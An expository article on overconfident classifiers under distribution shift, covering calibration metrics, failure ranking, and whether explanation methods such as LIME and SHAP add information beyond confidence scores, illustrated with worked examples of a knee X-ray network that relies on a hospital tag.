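# Overconfident classifiers under distribution shift, and whether explanations reveal the failures that confidence hides

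## Confidence, calibration, distribution shift and explanations

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a document, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers also output a confidence score between 0 and 1, which people read as the chance that the assigned class is right. That reading can be accurate on data that resemble the classifier's training data, but on other data the score is often far too high. Explanation methods indicate what in the input, or in the training data, led the classifier to its prediction. Some of their inventors hoped people could use them to find faults that ordinary test results do not show.

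Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, imagine an engineer who receives a neural network for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag visible in the films. We can extend this example by moving the network to a second hospital. At the first hospital, most films with the tag showed arthritic knees, so the network did well on test films from there and its high confidence matched its accuracy. The second hospital prints a similar tag on every film, including those of healthy knees, so the network labels many healthy knees arthritic with the same high confidence.

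The tag is a spurious feature because it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to it. Adebayo and colleagues point out that judging a feature to be spurious takes domain expertise, since nothing in the data themselves distinguishes a tag from a narrowed joint. The engineer is fictional, but networks do pick up such marks. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital system a chest X-ray came from, and it learned to detect a metal token that technicians place on the patient.

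The intuition is that a radiologist who saw the tag highlighted on a map of the network's evidence would have a reason to doubt the prediction, which a confidence score of 0.95 would not give her.

### Confidence and calibration

In a neural network the confidence score usually comes from the softmax function. The last layer produces one number for each class, the logit $z_k$. Softmax exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their sum, so that the outputs are positive and add up to 1. The class with the largest output is the prediction, and the largest output is the score:

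$$\hat p = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

This arithmetic does not guarantee that $\hat p$ is the probability of being right. When it is, the model is calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that later studies still use, which is that for every $p$, the share of correct predictions among those with confidence $p$ equals $p$. Of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. The definition refers to a particular distribution of inputs and labels, so calibration depends on the population as well as the model, and a network that is calibrated at one hospital can be miscalibrated at another.

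A finite test set rarely contains many predictions with exactly the same score, so researchers group predictions into bins. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the bins, with each bin weighted by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $B_m$ is the set of predictions whose scores fall in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}$ is the fraction of those predictions that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean score. An ECE of 0.30 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 30 percentage points on average. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each difference, you have to look at the individual bins to see whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

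ECE has several known defects. It depends on the number of bins and tends to overestimate the true error, according to *V-ECE* (2026), a paper on estimating calibration error. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that the measured value falls as the test set grows, even when the model's calibration stays fixed. A new site with a few hundred cases can therefore look worse than the training site with a large test set, simply because its sample is smaller. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) also points out that a low ECE does not imply high accuracy. For example, a classifier that guesses between two equally common classes and always reports 0.5 has an ECE of zero.

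Guo and colleagues found that large modern networks are overconfident even without distribution shift. Once such a network classifies almost all its training examples correctly, further training can still lower the loss by raising the scores, but accuracy on new data does not rise as much. The remedy is recalibration, which adjusts the scores after training. The most common form, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by one constant $T$, which the developer chooses on held-out data. The largest logit stays the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. On one standard image set, temperature scaling cut the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3%. But the method assumes that the held-out data and the later data come from the same distribution, which is no longer true when the classifier moves to another hospital. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural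 Networks* (2021) cites an earlier large comparison in which accuracy and calibration both deteriorated under shift.

### Two shifts with the same calibration error

Calibration concerns the values of the scores, but their order also matters. Failure ranking is how well a score places wrong predictions below right ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

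A hospital needs the predictions ranked by score for selective prediction, in which it accepts those whose score passes a threshold and refers the rest to a person. Guo and colleagues describe this use, saying that control should pass to a doctor when the network's confidence in its diagnosis is low.

Suppose the knee network sorts films into three grades (none, moderate, severe) and gives only two scores, 0.95 and 0.75, each to 100 films. At the training site, each score equals the fraction of those films that the network grades correctly. Now consider two possible new hospitals, A and B.

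| | Right out of 100 at 0.95 | Right out of 100 at 0.75 | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training site | 95 | 75 | 85% | 0 | 0.70 |
| Hospital A | 70 | 40 | 55% | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Hospital B | 55 | 55 | 55% | 0.30 | 0.50 |

The gaps are 0.25 and 0.35 at hospital A, and 0.40 and 0.20 at hospital B. Each bin holds half the films, so the average gap is 0.30 at both hospitals. Accuracy is also the same, so the hospitals would look equivalent from these two summary figures alone.

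The two hospitals differ when staff use the score to decide which predictions a radiologist reviews. With a threshold of 0.9, staff at each hospital accept 100 predictions and refer the other 100 to the radiologist. At hospital A, the accepted half contains 30 errors and the referred half 60, so the radiologist reviews most of the errors. At hospital B, each half contains 45, so choosing films at random would work as well.

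The difference persists after recalibration. With labelled films from the new hospital, an engineer can replace each score with the accuracy she observes at that score. At hospital A, 0.95 becomes 0.70 and 0.75 becomes 0.40, so the scores are lower but still usable. At hospital B, both become 0.55, which brings the ECE back to zero but gives every film the same score. She can use that score to decide whether to use the network there at all, but not to choose between films.

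Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, state the general point: AUROC depends on the order of the scores, and recalibration changes their values. (Strictly, this holds for any adjustment that preserves the order of the scores. With three or more classes, temperature scaling works on the whole set of logits and can make some inputs change places.)

### Kinds of distribution shift

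Distribution shift is any difference between the data used to train and calibrate a model and the data it receives in use. The term covers changes that make confidence scores less reliable in different ways.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. This can happen when a hospital gets a new scanner or its patients are older. A model that had learned the exact probability of each label for each input would stay calibrated, but a model that is calibrated only on average may not. Suppose that half the films scored 0.75 come from an old scanner, where the network is right 90% of the time, and half from a new one, where it is right 60% of the time. Its accuracy on these films is 75%, which matches the score. If 80% of the films with this score at the next hospital come from the new scanner, accuracy on them falls to 66%.

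Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, while the typical appearance of each class stays the same. In the chest X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, pneumonia was present in 34.2% of images from Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2% from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% from Indiana University. If only the prevalence differed, then by Bayes' rule an image with a correct pneumonia probability of 0.80 at Mount Sinai would have a probability of about 0.09 at the NIH. A classifier that still gave 0.80 there would be badly overconfident, but the order of the images from least to most likely pneumonia would not change.

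A third possibility is an unseen subtype of a known class. Su and colleagues illustrate it with a model that learns "vehicle" from aeroplanes and cars and "animal" from birds and cats, and is then shown ships and deer, which still belong to those two classes. In their example, the model labels the ship correctly and the deer as a vehicle, with equal confidence. The same situation arises when a biodiversity monitor has to classify a newly catalogued species of a known family. The image looks normal, so a check for poor image quality would not flag it.

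The remaining kind is an input from no known class, such as a hip X-ray sent to the knee network. Every answer is then wrong, and the useful response is to flag the input and withhold the prediction. Flagging inputs unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, and researchers often test it on inputs from unknown classes. From here on, a shifted input means one that comes from the changed distribution but still has a correct label among the model's classes. A detector that flags hip X-rays may miss a healthy knee X-ray with a misleading tag.

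Real shifts mix several kinds of change. The image datasets in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) include staining changes in tissue slides, geographic changes in wildlife photographs, and chest X-rays in which scanner, prevalence and population all differ at once. The hospital tag is also hard to classify. The shift is covariate in the sense that a specialist who reads the joint would grade the film as before, so the link between the whole image and the diagnosis has not changed. But the link between the diagnosis and the one feature the network uses has changed completely.

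### Explanations and how they are computed

Feature attribution scores each input feature by its contribution to a prediction. The features are pixels or patches in an image and words in a text. Three methods appear often in the literature.

To explain a single prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, with some words deleted or some image patches greyed out, and records the classifier's output for each copy. It then fits a linear model with only a few non-zero coefficients to these outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses those coefficients as the explanation.

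*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which starts from a base value, the model's average output when every feature is unknown. SHAP then reveals the features one at a time and records how the expected output changes at each step. A feature's SHAP value is the average change from revealing it, taken over all possible orders, and the values add up to the prediction minus the base value. Calculating them exactly takes a lot of computation, so practical versions such as Kernel SHAP estimate them by weighted linear regression on subsets of the features.

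Suppose the base value is 0.30 and the output is 0.70 with only the tag revealed, 0.40 with only the joint revealed and 0.90 with both. The tag adds 0.40 if it comes first and 0.50 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The joint adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.20 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is 0.15. The two values sum to 0.60, the difference between the base value and the prediction.

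A gradient map, or saliency map, needs only one backward pass through the network. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel and display its magnitude. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the class score most.

These numbers measure different things. In a linear model, the gradient for a feature is its weight $w$. The SHAP value, if the features are independent, is $w(x - \bar x)$, where $\bar x$ is the feature's average in some reference data. An engineer who took her reference films from the second hospital, where every film has the tag, would therefore get a SHAP value of zero for the tag even if the model depended on it heavily. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model used, and a method's name does not guarantee it.

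Other explanations don't score input features. Concept-based methods, the best known of which is TCAV, measure how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines. They suit an engineer who already suspects the tag, since she has to name it before she can test for it. Example-based methods present other cases: the nearest film with the same predicted label, the nearest one with a different label, or the training films that most influenced the prediction, which influence functions can rank. A person still has to notice if the influential films all bear a tag.

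One can also compare the distribution of attributions across many inputs at the old site with the distribution at the new one. A change in this distribution is an explanation shift. It is evidence about a population of inputs and is undefined for a single film.

The claim that explanations expose hidden faults goes back to *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME. In the paper, a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME attributed the classifier's predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The explanation therefore revealed a defect that held-out accuracy had missed. This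 leaves open whether the classifier's confidence on the web pages would also have revealed the defect.

### The argument that confidence suffices

The argument against bothering with explanations starts with decisions that require only a probability. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a physician who must choose whether to order a biopsy. The biopsy is worth 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent, and not ordering one is worth a fixed amount $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1. If the probability of disease is $p$, a biopsy is worth $p$ on average, so she should order one when $p$ exceeds $\epsilon$. She can apply this rule without knowing how $p$ was estimated.

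Accepting or referring a prediction works the same way. Suppose a wrong grade has a loss of 10 and a referral has a loss of 2. Accepting a prediction with confidence $p$ has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$, so the hospital should accept predictions with confidence above 0.8 and refer those below. At the training site, it accepts the 100 films at 0.95, grades five of them wrongly, and refers the others, for a total loss of 250. Accepting every film would give a loss of 300, and referring every film would give 400. If the score is calibrated, the user can decide from the score alone, and an explanation seems unnecessary.

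The argument holds only if the score is calibrated on the inputs the user meets, which is no longer true under shift. If staff keep the old threshold, the total rises to 500 at hospital A and 650 at hospital B. Staff at both hospitals would do better to refer every film.

The argument also implicitly assumes that no other available signal could separate right from wrong predictions with the same score. Even at the training site, the predictions for 25 of the 100 films scored 0.75 are wrong, and any signal that identified them would be useful. The case for using confidence alone is therefore not quite complete, though without shift, whoever proposes an extra signal has to show that it helps.

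Loss of calibration does not imply that explanations help. The most direct response is to recalibrate on labelled films from the new hospital. At the costs above, recalibration puts every score below the 0.8 threshold at both hospitals, and staff refer everything at a total cost of 400. If a referral costs 4, the threshold drops to 0.6 and the ranking that survives at hospital A becomes useful. Accepting the films now scored 0.70 and referring those scored 0.40 costs 700, against 800 for referring them all. At hospital B, no threshold beats treating all films alike, so if explanations can help, the case for them is clearest there.

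The value of an explanation is how much it improves expected decision quality when added to a stated set of other information. At hospital B, that depends on where the errors are. Suppose the attribution maps highlight the tag on 100 of the 200 films, and those 100 include 80 of the 90 errors. Referring them leaves 10 errors in the accepted half, compared with 45 when the confidence score is used to choose which films to refer. In the original case, however, hospital B prints the tag on every film. A faithful map might then highlight it on all 200, including both the arthritic knees that the network grades correctly and the healthy ones that it gets wrong. A radiologist could infer that the network is defective, but not which 90 predictions to reject.

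## When an explanation can add to a confidence score, in theory

When a confidence score becomes unreliable under shift, other information could help the user, but an explanation may not supply it. Guo, Ustun and Hullman offer a way to determine whether it does, using standard decision theory. One of their results appears to prove that explanations are worthless, but whether it applies to a user facing a shift depends on its assumptions.

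### The value of a signal

A decision task consists of the available actions, the possible states of the world, the utility of each action in each state, and the prior probability of each state. For the physician deciding on a biopsy, the state is whether the patient has the disease. A signal is anything she sees before she acts, such as the X-ray, the classifier's prediction, or an explanation of that prediction.

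Guo, Ustun and Hullman value a signal by what an ideal agent could achieve with it. This agent knows the joint distribution of signals and states, that is, how often each signal occurs together with each state. When she sees a signal $v$, she updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the action $a$ with the highest expected utility. Her average utility over all signals is the rational benchmark:

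$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\Bigl[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[u(a,s)\mid V=v\bigr]\Bigr]$$

Without a signal, she has to treat every case alike, so the best she can do is $R_\varnothing$, the average utility of the best single action. The value of information is $R_V - R_\varnothing$.

Suppose 30% of patients have the disease and not ordering a biopsy is worth 0.40. A biopsy for everyone is worth 0.30 on average, so without a test the physician orders none and gets 0.40. Now suppose a test splits the patients into two equal groups, with the disease in 55% of one and 5% of the other. She orders biopsies only for the high-risk group and gets an average of $(0.55 + 0.40)/2 = 0.475$, so the test is worth 0.075. If the rates were 35% and 25% instead, she would order no biopsies in either group, so the test would have zero value for this decision even though it would still be informative about the disease.

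### Why an ideal agent gains nothing from an explanation

Let $X$ be the features of a case, $\hat Y$ the prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from them. Proposition 1 of the paper is that

$$R_{X \cup \hat Y \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat Y}$$

so an ideal agent who has the features and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. Given the film and the prediction, SHAP returns the same values whether the patient turns out to be ill or healthy. Those values therefore cannot change the probability of illness for someone who has already taken full account of the film.

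The formal proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. If someone can produce one signal from another without looking at the state, the derived signal is a "garbling" of the original, and the original is worth at least as much in every decision problem. Here, an agent with the film and the prediction can compute the explanation, and an agent with all three can discard it, so each signal is a garbling of the other and neither agent has an advantage. The paper's proof covers deterministic explanations, but it extends to LIME, which alters the input at random, because the random draws are independent of the diagnosis.

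A corollary is that the ideal agent also gains nothing from the prediction if $X$ contains everything the model takes as input. The same reasoning implies that she gains nothing from the confidence score, though the paper does not spell out this step. Someone who could work out the exact probability of disease from the pixels would not need a classifier. The proposition therefore gives no reason to prefer a confidence score to an explanation.

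Guo, Ustun and Hullman conclude that anyone who offers explanations must be assuming that users fall short of the ideal, and in an appendix they describe some ways users might. A user may extract only a noisy version of the information in the features, like a radiologist who overlooks a faint line. A heat map can help her if it makes the relevant information easier to extract. A user may also hold correct beliefs but choose her actions somewhat erratically, and an explanation can help her if it lets her check the prediction. But a user who knows nothing about how features, predictions and states are related cannot benefit unless the explanation directly includes something like the probability that the prediction is correct.

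A user facing a distribution shift also differs from the ideal agent because she may have a good idea of the joint distribution at the old hospital, while the ideal agent knows the one at the new hospital.

The ideal agent also needs the model to compute an explanation, whereas real users learn about a model partly from its explanations. One of the paper's demonstrations puts a user in this position. The researchers trained one language model on toxic comments and another on non-toxic comments, then assigned each test prompt to one of them at random. The task was to judge which kind of model had produced the output. The explanations were features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can label. The ideal agent did better as the explanation grew from one feature to three, and with three she came close to the full benchmark.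 Another language model, standing in for a human auditor, judged 4 percentage points more cases correctly with five features than with none. One or two features brought no improvement.

In this audit the unknown state is the model itself. The features depend on the model's internals as well as on the input and output, so they are not a garbling of input and output, and Proposition 1 does not apply. (This reading goes beyond what the paper says about the audit.) Similarly, the engineer who wonders whether her knee network relies on the hospital tag wants to learn a fact about the network, and inspecting films and predictions one by one may not reveal it.

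### Theoretical, human-complementary and behavioural value

Since the ideal agent never needs an explanation, Guo, Ustun and Hullman use her to measure how much a less capable user could gain by using the features better. They define the theoretical value of explanation as $R_X - R_\varnothing$, the gap between using the features perfectly and ignoring them. This value is the same for every explanation method. If it is small, treating all cases alike is nearly optimal, and there is little point in running a study. A researcher can also calculate $R_Z - R_\varnothing$, the part of this value that an agent could obtain from the explanation alone.

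People usually know something before they see an explanation. The human-complementary value, $R_X - R_{A^H}$, therefore uses the decisions people make without the explanation, $A^H$, as its baseline instead of the prior. The benchmark $R_{A^H}$ is what an ideal agent could achieve if she saw only those decisions. The behavioural value is the average difference in utility between people who get the explanation and people who do not, preferably measured in a randomised experiment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretical value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by always taking the best single action.

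The paper estimates these quantities for the biopsy task on chest X-rays from MIMIC, a large hospital database, with a utility of 0.5 for not ordering a biopsy. The theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. This figure is for clusters of similar X-rays, because every film is unique and an agent fitted to individual films would appear to predict perfectly. On their own, LIME and SHAP attributions and nearest-neighbour examples were all worth much less than 0.12, although the examples did better than the attributions. The explanations by themselves also added little to decisions that the researchers simulated from radiology reports.

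Researchers can use an estimate like this to predict when an experiment is likely to fail. The paper reanalyses two earlier studies with human participants and argues that such an estimate would have shown that one of them was likely to fail.

### What an explanation must add to the score

None of these values is measured against a confidence score, which would require a different baseline. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) define the value of a signal $V$ over the information already present in an agent's decisions $D$ as $R(D \cup V) - R(D)$. They point out that this value may be small because the signal is irrelevant to the state or because the agent already uses the same information.

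We can put the confidence score $C$ in the place of $D$, which goes beyond both papers but follows from their definitions. The value of an explanation relative to the score alone is then $R_{C \cup Z} - R_C$. When the decision is whether to accept a prediction or refer it, this value is positive only under two conditions:

- For some inputs with the same confidence, $P(\text{correct} \mid C, Z)$ differs from $P(\text{correct} \mid C)$.
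- The difference is large enough to change the action.

Proposition 1 does not prevent an explanation from adding information here, because the confidence score is a single number between 0 and 1 and discards nearly everything in the image. If the radiologist also reads the film herself, the baseline should include her reading too, and an explanation that repeats what she has already noticed adds nothing.

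Inputs with the same calibrated score can have different true probabilities, as the films from the old and new scanners did at a score of 0.75. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) studies this kind of error, called grouping loss. In its simplest form, grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among inputs with the same score.

Nobody observes the true probability for a single patient, so the paper estimates a lower bound on the grouping loss. The method divides inputs with the same score into regions and measures how much the average outcome varies between them. The estimate is only a lower bound because the method misses variation within a region. The paper reports grouping loss in standard image and text networks, notably under distribution shift. An attribution could also define the regions, for instance by separating films where it highlights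 the tag from films where it doesn't. The variance between those regions would then measure how much the attribution adds to the score.

### A worked example with a hospital tag

In an invented example, a network makes 100 predictions at a new hospital, all with confidence 0.9. It relies on the lesion for 60 of them, and 54 of these are right. It relies on a tag for the other 40, and 16 of these are right. Accepting a right prediction scores +1, accepting a wrong one scores −3, and referring a case scores 0.

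With these payoffs, accepting a prediction that is right with probability $p$ is worth $p - 3(1-p) = 4p - 3$ on average, so the threshold for accepting is $p = 0.75$. The table shows the outcomes for four users who use this threshold but have different information.

| Information used | Accepted | Right | Wrong | Payoff per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence at face value (0.9) | 100 | 70 | 30 | −0.20 |
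| Recalibrated confidence (0.7) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Recalibrated confidence and a perfect attribution | 60 | 54 | 6 | 0.36 |
| Recalibrated confidence and a noisy attribution | 48 | 37.2 | 10.8 | 0.048 |

A user who trusts the 0.9 confidence score expects to gain 0.60 per case, so she accepts all 100 predictions. Only 70 are right and 30 are wrong, so her total is $70 - 90 = -20$, or −0.20 per case. Recalibration replaces 0.9 with 0.7, the accuracy at the new hospital. She now expects to lose 0.20 per case by accepting, so she refers all 100 cases and gets 0.

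A perfect attribution separates the lesion cases, which are right 90% of the time, from the tag cases, which are right 40% of the time. She accepts the lesion cases for a total payoff of $54 - 3 \times 6 = 36$. Accepting the tag cases would add $16 - 3 \times 24 = -56$, so she refers them. Her payoff is 0.36 per case.

The noisy attribution flags the tag in 28 of the 40 tag cases (70%) and, wrongly, in 24 of the 60 lesion cases (40%). If, within each group, it flags right and wrong predictions equally often, then $28 \times 0.4 + 24 \times 0.9 = 32.8$ of these 52 predictions are right on average, or 63%, so she refers them. On the same assumption, $4.8 + 32.4 = 37.2$ of the remaining 12 tag cases and 36 lesion cases are right, or 77.5%. This is just above the threshold, so she accepts them, for a net gain of $37.2 - 3 \times 10.8 = 4.8$, or 0.048 per case. The perfect attribution gains about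 eight times as much.

A slightly worse attribution would give her no benefit. If it flagged 60% of tag cases and still 40% of lesion cases, the unflagged predictions would be right 74.6% of the time and the flagged ones 65%. The explanation would still distinguish better predictions from worse ones, but both groups would fall below her 0.75 threshold, so she would refer every case, as she did without it.

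Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, prove that recalibrating the score and then applying the threshold from the utilities is the best possible use of the score alone. No cleverer adjustment of 0.9 could have earned more than 0 in the example. They divide the total loss from imperfect probabilities into a part that recalibration removes, here 0.20, and a part due to the grouping loss, here 0.36. (These figures assume that every lesion case has a true probability of exactly 0.9 and every tag case exactly 0.4.)

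The grouping loss alone does not determine how much a user could gain, because the gain also depends on where the true probabilities lie relative to the threshold. The authors therefore derive bounds. In the example the true probabilities have a mean of 0.7 and a variance of 0.06, and the lower and upper bounds are

$$4\,\bigl[0.06 - 0.7\,(0.75 - 0.7)\bigr] = 0.10 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 4\,\Bigl(\sqrt{0.06 + 0.05^2} - 0.05\Bigr) = 0.40$$

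The factor 4 is the sum of the 1 gained by accepting a right prediction and the 3 lost by accepting a wrong one. For a given variance, the potential gain tends to be largest when the recalibrated score is close to the threshold, because small differences between cases then change the action.

### What the user must know about the tag cases

In the example, the user with the perfect attribution knew that the classifier was right on 40% of tag cases, but the attribution did not give her that figure. If the classifier had been right on 36 of the 40 tag cases, the maps would have been the same, and she should have accepted all 40 predictions.

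*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this point. When people already see the prediction, an explanation derived from the model alone cannot improve their understanding of the right label or of the model's errors, unless we assume that they have some intuition about the task. The proof resembles the garbling argument in that the explanation is independent of the true label, given the input and the model. The paper's example is an alien who cannot read and has to sort articles by topic. When the alien sees "basketball" highlighted, it can learn that the model connects this string with sport, but it cannot judge whether the connection is sound.

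They describe two kinds of intuition that could help. Someone may know whether a feature is relevant, or whether it should push the prediction in the direction it did. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) says users have to compare their own correct intuition about the task with what the explanation reveals about the model.

A radiologist can recognise that a hospital tag is irrelevant to a diagnosis. But that judgement does not by itself show that the prediction's probability of being correct is below 0.75, and judgements of relevance can also mislead. Chen and colleagues discuss a model for spotting fake hotel reviews that relied on the word "Chicago". The word was a useful clue in this dataset because the reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a review tend to give fewer specific details about the place. A reader who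 thought the word was irrelevant and rejected every prediction that relied on it would have rejected some correct ones.

Background knowledge can sometimes supply the missing accuracy figure. Suppose all 100 predictions in the example are positive diagnoses, and the tag has no connection with the disease at the new hospital. Predictions based on the tag are then correct about as often as those patients have the disease. A radiologist who knows that roughly 40% of such patients have it can estimate the accuracy at about 0.4 without labelling any films.

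Otherwise she needs labelled cases from the new hospital. Chen and colleagues suggest showing an explanation together with the model's accuracy when it relies on the highlighted feature, which even the alien could act on. This is consistent with their theorem because the accuracy comes from labelled data, not from the model alone. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues describe a similar method for automatic decisions, which recalibrates the score separately within regions of the input space. If the probabilities are correct, decisions based on these scores are at least as good as those based on ordinary recalibration. But if the regions are too small, each contains too few labelled cases for a reliable estimate.

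The number of labels needed depends heavily on the quality of the attribution. With the perfect attribution, about 8 labelled tag cases and 16 labelled lesion cases would typically put each group's accuracy two standard errors from the threshold. With the noisy attribution, accuracy on the unflagged predictions is only 2.5 percentage points above the threshold, so reaching two standard errors would take about 1,100 labelled cases from that group. With that many labels, an engineer could also consider retraining the network.

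Using old data for this purpose can do harm. Suppose that at the first hospital, among predictions at 0.9, those that relied on the tag were right 98% of the time and those that relied on the lesion 70%. A user who had learned these rates would accept the tag cases at the new hospital and refer the lesion cases. She would earn −0.56 per case, less than the −0.20 from taking the score at face value. An ideal agent never loses from an additional signal because she knows when to ignore it, but someone with an outdated joint distribution can.

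The example also leaves open whether an explanation is the best way to separate the two groups. If only the films in the tag group had a tag, a tag detector would do as well as the perfect attribution. If every film has one, the detector is useless, and the user needs to know which predictions depend on the tag. An attribution might show this, but so might the method Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues used, which divides the network's internal representation into regions and needs no explanation.

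### Perturbing the input

Another way to look for extra information is to change the input slightly and check whether the prediction changes. A prediction seems less trustworthy if rotating the image by two degrees changes it. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) examine scores of this kind, computed from six mild changes such as blur, added noise and higher contrast. They explain how such a score can be redundant even though it takes several extra runs of the model.

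It starts from the logit margin $\gamma$, the gap between the largest logit and the runner-up on the unaltered image. Let $\Delta$ be the logit displacement, the vector of changes in the logits when someone perturbs the image. If the predicted label flips, then

$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert_2$$

To see why, let $\hat y$ be the original prediction and $j$ the class that overtakes it. The logit of $j$ started at least $\gamma$ below that of $\hat y$, so overtaking it requires $\Delta_j - \Delta_{\hat y} \ge \gamma$. The difference between two coordinates of a vector is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the vector's length, which gives the inequality.

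If the logits are 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the margin is 1.5. A displacement of $(-0.5, +0.6, 0)$ has length 0.78, and the bound $\sqrt 2 \times 0.78 = 1.10$ is less than the margin, so the label cannot flip. A displacement of $(-0.8, +0.8, 0)$ raises the bound to 1.60, so the label can flip, and it does because the first two logits become 3.2 and 3.3.

Whether a label flips therefore depends on the margin and the displacement. The margin is already available from the original output, so any new information has to come from the displacement. Kalita and Singh turn this into a redundancy condition: if the displacement is independent of correctness given the original logits, then

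$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{logits, consistency}) = P(\text{correct} \mid \text{logits})$$

and no score that combines the two can rank failures better than the best score based on the logits alone. Consistency can help only if right and wrong predictions with the same logits tend to respond differently to the perturbation. The authors expect this when something has corrupted the original output, as noise or a deliberate attack can, and their measurements broadly agree.

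The baseline here is the full set of logits, which can contain more information than the confidence score. Softmax outputs of (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) and (0.50, 0.25, 0.25) both give a confidence of 0.50, but the margins between the top two logits are 0.02 and 0.69. A consistency score could improve on confidence by distinguishing these two predictions, yet still be redundant for anyone who can see the logits. With only two classes, the confidence determines the margin, so the margin adds no information.

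The redundancy condition also applies to feature attributions, although Kalita and Singh do not make the connection. LIME, for instance, records how the output changes when it removes parts of the input. Suppose two films have identical logits, but greying out the tag makes the score drop sharply on one and leaves it at 0.9 on the other. The network then relied on the tag only for the first film. In the worked example, predictions that rely on the tag are wrong more often, so the response to greying it out depends on correctness even at fixed logits, and the attribution is not redundant. A consistency score based on a slight blur could miss this difference, because the blur might leave the tag legible on both films.

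Theory can rule out some signals without an experiment. For example, a heat map whose brightness depended only on the confidence score could not improve on the score. For most other explanations, whether they can improve on it depends on quantities that have to be measured. Suppose the network had been right on 32 of the 40 tag cases instead of 16. Accepting everything would then earn 0.44 per case, and a perfect attribution would add nothing, even though the tag would be just as irrelevant to the disease and the network would rely on it just as much.

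## How confidence behaves on shifted inputs

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) is usually cited for the claim that confidence becomes unreliable under shift. It compared several ways of producing confidence scores and found that calibration generally got worse when the data changed. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that this happened even where models kept some of their accuracy.

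Recent measurements on ordinary classifiers mostly agree. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports on a network trained and calibrated on images of digits from postal mail and house numbers. Its ECE was about 1.5% on those images and 16.2% on a different collection of handwritten digits. As with hospitals A and B, ECE does not show whether the confidence score still ranks failures usefully, and fewer studies measure that.

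### New subtypes of known classes

Su and colleagues measured both calibration and failure ranking. They trained networks to sort images into broad classes such as "bear" or "musical instrument", using only some subtypes of each class, and then tested them on the held-out subtypes. They used five architectures, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), and started every network from random weights, so none could have seen the held-out subtypes in earlier training.

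The table gives the range of losses across architectures, in percentage points. The AUROC figures measure failure ranking for one network per benchmark, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on the others.

| Benchmark | Broad classes | Subtypes seen / unseen | Loss of accuracy | Loss of confidence | AUROC, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 60 / 40 | 34.8–39.9 | 7.2–12.4 | 0.89 → 0.73 |
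| ImageNet-25 | 25 | 383 / 3,872 | 29.4–34.0 | 8.6–11.3 | 0.93 → 0.78 |
| BREEDS Living-17 | 17 | 34 / 34 | 28.7–37.2 | 7.3–9.8 | 0.93 → 0.75 |
| BREEDS Nonliving-26 | 26 | 52 / 52 | 32.9–38.6 | 8.5–16.2 | 0.92 → 0.76 |
| iNaturalist | 25 | 3,427 / 3,427 | 7.4–12.8 | 2.0–4.3 | 0.90 → 0.85 |

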